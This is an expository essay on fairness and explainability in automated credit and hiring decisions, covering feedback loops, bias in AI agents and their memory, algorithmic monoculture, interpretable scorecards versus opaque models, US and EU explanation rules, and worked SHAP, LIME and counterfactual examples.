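A stable model can still do harm. Suppose both groups would default at a rate of 4% on a very cheap loan. In group A, each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the real default rate by half a point. If the lender starts with an estimate of 4%, it observes 6%, retrains, observes 7%, and approaches a stable point of 8%. The forecast is then exactly right and would pass an accuracy test, even though the lender's own pricing caused half of the defaults. Group B has smaller savings, so each point of predicted risk raises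 its default rate by three-quarters of a point, and its stable point would be 16%. After three rounds of retraining, the estimate reaches 10.9%. If the lender uses its original 10% cut-off, it stops lending to group B and gets no further data about it.

Attempts to correct a disparity can have delayed effects too. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modelled how a loan changes the borrower's credit score. In the simulation, repayment raised the score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150. A borrower's score therefore rises on average only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

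Suppose the lender lowers its 75% cut-off for group B to bring the approval rates closer together. A new borrower with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 credit score points on average, but one with a 60% chance loses 15. A moderate correction would therefore improve group B's scores, while a larger one could lower them and make the next loan harder to get. The simulation covers a single round of lending and measures welfare only by credit score, which leaves out benefits a borrower may reasonably care about more, such as the car she bought with the loan.

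### How an agent carries a mistake forward

All of this applies to an ordinary scoring model, but an agent also chooses which evidence to seek, and that evidence may be easier to find for some people than for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one form of this problem, called retrieval bias, in which the software that searches documents for an agent favours recent, well-documented material in widely used languages. A person who asks about a benefit scheme in Santali, a minority language of India, may get an answer based on an English circular, or no answer.

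Early mistakes also affect later steps. Zhu and colleagues warn that multi-step planning can amplify a small bias as it passes through the tasks that depend on it. A simple calculation shows why long runs are risky. If an agent takes 20 steps, each correct 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, its chance of success is:

0.99^20 = 0.82

With 95% accuracy per step, the chance falls to 0.95^20 = 0.36.

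The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are. An agent that misreads a payslip at step 2 will probably make several later errors as a result. With an average accuracy of 95% per step, 95% of runs contain no error if all the errors fall in the same 5% of files, but no run is error-free if every run contains exactly one error. Calculating the success rate therefore requires knowing how errors cluster, as well as the accuracy per step.

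Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent that errs in 5% of steps notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they do damage, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. If the lasting errors are independent, its chance of success rises from 36% to 82%. But recovery may differ between groups. For example, an agent might check payslips against a payroll database that covers most of group A's employers but few of group B's, and so repair 80% of errors for group A but only 50% for group B. Its success rates would then be 82% for group A and 60% for group B, even though it makes initial errors at the same rate for both.

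No good evidence yet shows that agents discriminate more than single answers do. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, changing only the name on each file. In some tests they asked for an immediate decision, and in others they asked the model to reason first, simulate a panel, or say whether it wanted more information. Most gaps between names were no larger than the variation between repeated calls, and the added steps did not widen the gaps, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A small effect remained in hiring, where typically White male names scored lowest. However, each test was a single call to the model without tools, so an early choice could not change the evidence available later.

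The same researchers found a statistical error in their own first draft, which compared the spread among six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The largest gap among six random numbers averages about 2.25 times the gap between two, so a model that treated everyone alike would have appeared biased.

### Bias in an agent's memory

Many agents store notes or past cases and look them up when they handle a new case. For a lender, this brings back the problem of selective labels. A past refusal has no repayment outcome, so an agent that copies it has no evidence that the refusal was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a guess in an agent's notes, such as "likely low income", can become a standing fact about someone. A request to correct the person's official records wouldn't remove the guess, because those records don't contain it.

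Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, tested how recruiters' past choices affect an AI recruiting agent. They built the agent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and gave it records of the candidates whom 1,000 simulated recruiters had shortlisted. The agent used these records to rewrite each recruiter's request, and 60.5% of the rewritten requests mentioned a gender preference. It then ranked lists of ten men and ten women, and the researchers measured each sex's share of the list, giving more weight to the top places. The men's share rose from 53% to 58% when the recruiter's record favoured men, and fell from 52% to 40% when it favoured women. Removing explicit gender words from the files reduced the bias, but words such as "waitress" still hinted at gender.

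Remarks from users can have a similar effect. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six models with three memory systems through 100 exchanges. The users asked ordinary test questions, but up to 30% of these included a stereotyped remark, such as a complaint blaming a setback on some group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the models score people who differed only in a demographic trait.

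The differences in scores between groups grew over time in several of the openly available models. Remarks about one trait also affected decisions about others. About 70% of these cross-effects were increases, compared with about half if the changes were random and unrelated. For instance, remarks that poor people are unreliable often went along with lower hiring scores for racial minorities. In closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, the differences stayed nearly flat even with frequent remarks. Having a second model label biased memories before the main model used them cut the growth by roughly half, but a small model given this task mostly failed to recognise the bias.

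### Agents that pass judgements to each other

Firms can divide a decision among several agents, hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. This may help slightly on average. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), groups of three language models discussed credit and income cases until they agreed. On most measures, the median gap between men and women was a little smaller than when the models worked alone.

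The exceptions were large. In the most extreme case, a group's gap was about ten times that of one of its members, partly because a tiny initial gap is easy to multiply. In another group, the three models had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points individually and more than 13 together, while a different group's gap was smaller than any of its members'. The income test used only 488 people, so a change of two points amounts to a handful of cases. Still, given these results, a firm has little reason to assume that three acceptable models will be acceptable as a group.

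Agents in a chain can also mistake agreement for evidence. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) asked chains of agents to divide probability among three candidates, such as visa applicants. Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning, and the probabilities became more one-sided at each step. In one example, the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often produce innovative achievements. The first agent favoured the youngest candidate, and later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. An agent instructed to re-examine the earlier judgements sometimes reduced the imbalance, but only briefly.

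These results are better evidence of how bias grows than of how much discrimination to expect. The prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which no lender should do, and the main measure shows how one-sided a choice is, regardless of which group benefits. The candidates here differed only in demographic traits, but when candidates differ in qualifications, a chain could also become more one-sided because it had correctly identified the best one.

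An independent check can help if its errors have a different source. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to favour one sex when predicting whether students would pass a course. Adding a conventional statistical model, with a judge agent to settle disagreements, cut the effect of one biased agent by 74% on average. The protection weakened when every agent, including the judge, had the biased instructions. The researchers conclude that the combined bias can exceed the sum of the individual biases, but in the mathematics data this held for only two of the five models.

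### One model at many firms

If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can normally try another. Suppose five lenders each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all five reject about 2 in every 1,000 people. If they use the same model and cut-off, all five reject the same 300. Researchers call this reliance on a shared system algorithmic monoculture.

Sharing a hiring algorithm can hurt firms too. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a separate, less accurate method. When firms use separate methods, a good candidate whom one firm overlooks may impress the next, whereas a shared algorithm repeats the same mistake.

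The best evidence from actual hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, that figure would have been about 3%, based on the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with less than 0.1% by the same rough calculation.

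Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with a study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where the number of people rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applications were, by design, about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ, and competent screeners would agree about some of them even if they shared no software. The pymetrics results also don't show that anyone was shut out completely. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models.

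Language models could spread this kind of agreement to firms that buy from different vendors. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models from ten developers to choose between pairs of job candidates. When the models had been trained only on general text, at least nine of the ten rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases, compared with about 1% if each had chosen by coin toss. After the further training that turns such models into usable assistants, the figure was 17.3%.

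Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Candidates over 40 faced near-universal rejection 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. The candidates were short synthetic profiles, and one candidate in each pair had to be rejected, so the figures don't estimate how many real applicants would find no job.

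*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not leave the same people with nothing. If ten firms share an algorithm and each hire one person, the first takes the top-ranked candidate and the second chooses from those who remain, so a candidate the first firm passed over may still get the next job. The number of people left without work depends on the number of jobs, while the shared algorithm changes which people are left out.

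This reply works better for jobs than for credit. Lenders don't usually have a fixed number of loans, so an applicant below a shared cut-off stays below it however many others have borrowed. A shared model also removes one of the few ways to discover that the cut-off is wrong. If every lender underestimates group B in the same way, nobody lends to its members, and the credit bureau has no repayment data to correct the estimate.

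## The view that only a model people can read should decide

A lender that can't explain an opaque model could choose not to use it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can follow from the inputs to the result, and that explaining a black box afterward is no substitute.

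### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the same model, and the lender could use it instead. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a rejected applicant can't tell which group she is in.

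An explanation can also match a model's results while misdescribing how the model reached them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be rearrested. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, giving the false explanation that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is Black.

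This argument doesn't rule out every explanation from methods such as SHAP and LIME. An applicant needs the few reasons that decided her case, and a short list can be correct even if it is incomplete. But the lender needs a way to verify the list, and with a readable model it can check the reasons against the model's calculation.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data, where each row is a person and each column a meaningful fact such as income. She argues that limited data usually leave room for many different models of similar accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. That is a good reason to look for one, but it may not exist for a particular lender's data.

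Comparisons on a fixed data set also miss one benefit of readability. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

### How a readable model works

The generalised additive model is a more flexible relative of the scorecard. It draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give the formula:

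f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ might be the number of missed payments and g₁ the curve that turns it into points. A person can plot each curve and see how many points any value contributes. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves are step functions.

Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, so that a missed payment can count for more when card balances are high. With 23 inputs there are 253 possible pairs, and a person can study only a few of them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that common methods learn shapes too irregular for a practitioner to check meaningfully against what experts know. His models, which use simpler shapes, were about as accurate as standard additive models on six data sets and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

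A developer can also impose a monotonic constraint, which lets a curve move in only one direction. For example, more missed payments must never raise a score. Without the constraint, a model might raise the score for a third missed payment because the few past borrowers with three happened to repay. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard way to prevent this. For missed payments, it replaces the count with a series of yes-or-no questions: at least one, at least two, and so on. Training sets a penalty for each "yes" but can't make any penalty negative. If the first missed payment lowers the score by 35 points and the second by another 20, a third can only leave the score unchanged or lower it further.

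The invented lender might use those penalties in a new version of its scorecard, with the same cut-off of 100 points:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years | None: 55; one: 20; two or more: 0 |
| Share of card limits used | Under a third: 40; a third to two-thirds: 25; more: 5 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 30%: 35; 30% to 40%: 20; more: 0 |

An applicant has missed no payments and uses half of her card limits. Her debts, including the new loan, would cost $1,300 a month, and her file gives her income as $3,100. Debt payments would therefore take 42% of her income, and her score is:

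55 + 25 + 0 = 80

The lender rejects her and finds the reasons by subtracting her points from the maximum for each input. She lost 35 points for debt payments, 15 for card use and none for missed payments, so the notice lists debt payments first and card use second. She can also work out that cutting her debt payments by $60 a month would change the result by raising her score to 100, while using less of her card limits would raise it only to 95.

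Even with this readable model, the lender has to choose how to rank the reasons, although the model makes that choice visible. If the lender compared her with the average applicant, who might get 20 points for card use, her 25 would be better than average and card use would no longer be a reason.

Rudin describes another kind of readable model, a list of conditions, any one of which leads to rejection. One condition might be a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, the lender needs to show a rejected applicant only one that she met. But if she met several, fixing only that one wouldn't get her the loan.

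### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The result most favourable to Rudin comes from a 2018 challenge run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, each with 23 inputs, and according to Rudin it told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She and her colleagues, including Chen, submitted an additive model instead and won a recognition award. In their later paper, the additive model had an AUC of 0.806, against 0.800 for both XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees) and the best neural network. Data preparation mattered more than the type of model. Logistic regression scored 0.771 on the raw inputs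 and 0.801 after the team converted them into yes-or-no thresholds.

These data suited a readable model. The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), points out that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every input is meaningful in itself, as these were. The data also had a far higher default rate than an ordinary loan portfolio, with about half the borrowers defaulting.

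*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, by Zhao and Cochran (2025) for FinRegLab, found a larger gap. On credit bureau data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.865 and XGBoost had 0.883. In a simulation that approved everyone with a predicted default risk below 3%, XGBoost raised the approval rate from 65.2% to 67.7% and approved fewer of the people who later defaulted.

Approval rates rose more for some groups than for others. Among people with recent serious problems on their credit record, the rate rose from 8.5% to 13.1%. It rose from 56.7% to 60.2% for Black and Hispanic applicants and from 69.0% to 71.5% for White applicants, which raised the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.84. Choosing the simpler model would therefore have denied loans to some creditworthy people, especially those with damaged records. However, the sample contained a larger share of people with good credit than the general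 population, and the test data came from the same period as the training data, so the study doesn't show which model would perform better in a recession.

Newer opaque models have widened the gap. A tabular foundation model has already trained on many tables, most of them artificial. The lender gives it past loans with known outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program, and 0.715 for logistic regression.

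The foundation model, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers best but was worse at estimating how many would default. It predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. A lender can correct the overall level afterwards, but would have much more trouble telling an applicant how the model reached her score, because the prediction depends on both the model's earlier training and the past loans supplied with her file.

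Neither of these studies tested an additive model, so they probably overstate how much a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model. *TabArena* (2025), a broader benchmark, rates methods across many kinds of tabular data on the Elo scale used in chess. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that also includes some pairs of variables, scored 1292, compared with 919 for linear models and 1532 for the best version of LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. By the usual Elo formula, the additive model would beat the linear one about nine times in ten but LightGBM only about one time in five. The ratings don't show by how much each would win.

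Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets and found that neither additive models nor neural networks consistently performed better, although the networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs. Neural networks are a weaker comparison than boosted trees, which usually outperform them on tabular data. Additive models may also hold up better when conditions change. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) found that its additive model ranked in the top third on a large benchmark and had an advantage over LightGBM when the test cases differed from the training cases.

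For a large lender, then, a readable model is probably slightly less accurate than a black box. Rudin proposed two rules. The first would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well, so a lender could escape the ban by pointing to even a small gap. The second would require a firm that uses a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that a regulator could judge whether the difference justifies using the black box.

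Rudin also argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. That is plausible, but reducing bias may not require a readable model. Blattner, Stark and colleagues worked with FinRegLab on credit models ranging from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that the project's most effective methods generated many alternative models and compared their accuracy and disparities. These methods worked better than finding the inputs behind a disparity and adjusting them one by one.

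### An agent prepares the file and a scorecard decides

No one can read a large language model in Rudin's sense. But a lender that accepts her argument can still use an agent to collect documents and fill in a fixed set of fields, such as monthly income and number of missed payments. Ordinary software then applies the scorecard, compares the total with the cut-off and writes the notice based on where the applicant lost points. The agent can't change the points or add a recommendation.

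Rudin's team used a similar design in its early work on the electrical grid, turning sources that included free-text repair tickets into meaningful inputs for short, readable models. In lending, bank statements are an obvious source of such inputs. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025), which concerns small firms in Malaysia, cites research suggesting that transaction data can improve predictions and widen access to credit. The gain may be modest. When Zhao and Cochran added bank account data to their logistic regression, approvals at the 3% cut-off rose by only half a point, but their sample included few people with little credit history, who might benefit most.

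The design prevents some of the bias found in language models. If two files have the same values in every field, they get the same score, whatever the applicants' names. But the agent still fills in the fields. Suppose the applicant with 80 points is the one whose payslip leaves out a second job, and her real income is $3,900. Her debt payments would take only 33% of that, so she would score 100 and get the loan. If the agent misses the second job, the scorecard rejects her, and the notice correctly explains a score calculated from the wrong income.

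This can produce a disparity even if the scorecard treats every file alike, and someone reading the scorecard would not find the cause. For example, 100 applicants in each group might, like her, reach the cut-off only if the lender counted a second income. If the agent asks 90 of them for bank statements in group A and 60 in group B, the scorecard approves 90 and 60, an impact ratio of 0.67.

A short scorecard has fewer entries that could be wrong. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, 73% of 130-item files contain at least one error, compared with 3% of three-item files. But each of the three items also counts for more, and this applicant lost 20 points because of one wrong income figure.

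Supporters of the design can reply that extraction is easier to check than judgement. For each field, the agent can store the value along with the document and line it came from. Software can confirm that $3,100 appears on that line, and the lender can show the applicant the completed fields before calculating the score. This works only if the fields record facts. If one of them is "job stability: low", the agent has already made the judgement, and the scorecard only converts it into points.

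Source links help a reviewer catch misread figures but not missing ones. A link to the payslip can confirm that it shows $3,100, but not that the applicant has no other income. To deal with omissions, the lender also has to take the choice of evidence away from the agent. It could require bank statements from everyone whose stated income exceeds the payslip by more than 5%. A field with no evidence should also be marked "missing", not zero. Chen and colleagues' model gives separate points to three kinds of missing value, so a reviewer can see how each one affects the score.

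Fixed evidence rules require some people to provide documents unnecessarily and may disadvantage people who are paid in cash. The lender would also have to check a sample of completed fields against the original documents for each group to see whether the agent misses more information for some groups than for others.

### Free text, images and unusual cases

The design works best when a few facts settle the decision, as in a small loan, and less well for prior authorisation. A doctor's letter may explain that a patient can't take the usual drug because of how two of her conditions interact. An agent could reduce this to "tried standard treatment: no", and the rule would then refuse the expensive alternative. The insurer could add a field for medical exceptions, but filling it in would require judging whether the letter describes one, which is most of the decision.

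Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of a bird with the head of a known species, and bases its decision on the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but may not know why two patches of an X-ray count as alike, because the network also learns its measure of similarity.

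Unusual cases are a problem even for tabular data, because they often depend on a combination of facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate. A purely additive model can offset the penalty for a seasonal worker's harmless employment gap by adding points for seasonal work, but then it also rewards seasonal workers who had no gap. A developer can add a term for that pair of inputs if someone has noticed the pattern.

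Rudin would reply that people can at least see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects many judges don't know this. A loan officer can see from the three-line scorecard that it leaves out the reason for a missed payment, such as a month in hospital. The applicant benefits only if an officer looks at her file and has the authority to depart from the score.

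## The view that an opaque system may decide if it explains each decision

Lenders relied on the judgement of loan officers long before they had scorecards, and nobody could inspect how an officer weighed a file. US law still allows lenders to decide this way, as long as they give rejected applicants the actual reasons. Supporters of opaque models want the same rule for AI, so that a lender could use a model of any complexity if the lender can explain each decision accurately.

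### Why the reasons for one decision might be enough

An inaccurate model harms applicants as well as lenders. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, a lender that insisted on logistic regression would have approved 25 fewer people in every 1,000 than one that used boosted trees, though an additive model might have closed some of that gap.

Supporters also doubt that many people need to understand the whole model. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the lender had her facts right and what she could change before applying again. She could learn neither from a printout of several hundred decision trees. An official who investigates her complaint also starts with that one decision.

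Rudin objects that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. This objection is strong against explanations from a second, simpler model that imitates the lender's. It is weaker against methods that rerun the lender's own model on altered versions of the applicant's file, because their results come from the model itself. But someone has to choose the alterations, and that choice can change the explanation.

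Accurate reasons can also leave bias undetected. If an agent misreads payslips from group B's employers, each notice may correctly cite the low income on file, and no single applicant can see the pattern.

### What US lenders must tell a rejected applicant

The US rules on reasons are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see how it relates to repayment. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons,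 but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

The interpretation also covers lenders that combine a score with judgement, as many agents would. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the invented lender's scoring model rejects her, the notice must cite inputs to that model. If she passes scoring and the agent then rejects her because of something in her bank statements, the notice must cite that. If her score falls in a grey band and a further assessment leads to rejection, the reasons must come from both stages.

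The interpretation's rule for decisions based on judgement is harder to apply to agents, because the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and an agent isn't a person. Applying the rule to an agent would require a record of what it used. The lender also can't cite an incomplete application if it had enough information to decide and did so. If the agent scores a file without asking for bank statements, the lender can't later blame the applicant for not sending them.

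The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in Circular 2022-03. As the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, the agency told lenders that they could not excuse a violation by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately describe the real ones.

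Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. It withdrew 67 documents that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The CFPB may since have restored its position on complex algorithms, but the evidence is thin. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, and that the circular holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons when they use machine learning. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders. The CFPB's newsroom announcements don't mention such a circular. The reported content, month and serial number match those of the 2022 circular, so Liput may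 have confused the two.

The CFPB withdrew guidance about the regulation, but the regulation and its official interpretation remain, so a lender's basic duty still stands. A lender that can't work out why its model rejected an applicant can't send them an accurate notice. States are also making their own rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted AI rules covering both activities.

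### The European ruling on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions made solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how this right applies to credit scores. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how her score had been calculated, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate.

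A second Austrian court then had to decide what the company must disclose and appointed an expert. The expert wanted the woman to receive her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For example, she would learn whether ages 25 and 29 counted equally. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

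The CJEU required the company to provide an explanation but not to disclose the algorithm itself. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, the court held in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, according to the CJEU's press release. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, explains that if the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

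The Court also said that a complex formula would not be a clear enough explanation. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This supports the view that an opaque system can be acceptable if each person gets an explanation. But the expert's longer list would have let the woman verify the explanation herself.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

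SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose another lender, which serves riskier borrowers, uses boosted trees and rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 40%. To keep the arithmetic short, its model has only two inputs. An applicant earns $2,400 a month and uses 90% of her card limits. The typical applicant earns $4,200 and uses 35%. The lender runs the model on four files:

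| Income | Card use | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.20 |
| Hers | Typical | 0.35 |
| Typical | Hers | 0.30 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.60 |

Her low income alone raises the prediction by 0.15, and her high card use alone raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects, because a low income raises the prediction more when card use is high. The lender needs a rule for dividing this extra 0.15 between the two inputs.

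SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. The contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in set S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The formula amounts to adding the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each input causes in the prediction.

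Two inputs have only two possible orders. If income comes first, it adds 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. If it comes second, it adds 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The contributions are therefore:

- **Income:** (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225
- **Card use:** (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175

The two add up to 0.40, the whole difference between her prediction and the baseline. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that always accounts for the full difference, gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs, gives no credit to an input that never affects the prediction, and, when two models are added together, gives each input the sum of its credits from both.

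A model with 23 inputs has about 8.4 million possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample or uses shortcuts for decision trees. It also usually replaces the single typical applicant with a background group and averages the predictions. This can create unrealistic files, such as one with a very low income and a very large mortgage.

### Turning contributions into reason codes

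A lender can't send an applicant the number 0.225, so it converts the contributions into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "income too low for amount requested". The software ranks the inputs by how much they counted against her, selects the top ones, and looks up the phrase for each. In this example, the notice would list income first and card use second.

Grouping inputs under one code can change the order. Suppose a larger model measures card use in three ways, with contributions of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, while income contributes 0.15. Income comes first if each input has its own code, but card use comes first, with 0.19, if the three card measures share a code and the lender adds up their contributions.

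The choice of baseline can matter even more. The lender could compare the applicant with someone it barely approved, rather than with the typical applicant. People near the cut-off might have incomes almost as low as hers but much lower card use:

| | Typical applicant | Barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income and card use | $4,200; 35% | $2,600; 40% |
| Baseline prediction | 0.20 | 0.36 |
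| Prediction with her income only | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Prediction with her card use only | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Prediction with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contribution of income | 0.225 | 0.03 |
| Contribution of card use | 0.175 | 0.21 |

Against the second baseline, card use accounts for most of the difference, and the lender might leave income out of the notice. Both columns use the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic is correct in both, but the first shows what makes her riskier than applicants in general, while the second shows what separates her from people who only just qualified for a loan.

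Under the CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system may explain a decision by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. The interpretation assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard, so a lender that uses SHAP with an opaque model would have to show that its results are substantially similar.

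The second baseline is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down. Whichever baseline it uses, the lender should choose before it sees the cases and record the choice. Otherwise it could pick the one that produces the less embarrassing reason.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, another feature attribution method, describes how a model behaves on files similar to one applicant's. It creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula might show that, for people like her, each additional ten points of card use raises the predicted chance of default by four percentage points.

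The result depends on how widely LIME samples around the applicant's file. Suppose the predicted risk jumps when card use passes 80% and is nearly flat on either side. For an applicant at 90%, LIME gives card use little weight if its copies of her file range from 85% to 95%, but a great deal if they range from 60% to 100%. The formula may also fit the model poorly even close to her file, so the lender needs to check the fit before using the formula to write a notice.

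A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a target instead of a list of contributions. Finding one is a minimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.40

Here x is her file, x′ is an altered file, f is the model, and d is the distance between the two files. A common measure of distance divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread. Suppose the spread is $1,200 for income and 25 percentage points for card use. The model would approve her if her income rose from $2,400 to $3,600, a distance of 1.0, or if her card use fell from 90% to 45%, a distance of 1.8. The explanation would use the income change because its distance is smaller.

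But she may find it easier to pay down a card than to raise her income by half. If the lender tells the software to keep income fixed, the explanation becomes "you would have been approved if you had used no more than 45% of your card limits". The lender should also exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and can show her more than one option. The distance formula therefore includes a judgement about what an applicant can easily change, and the advice is useless if that judgement is poor.

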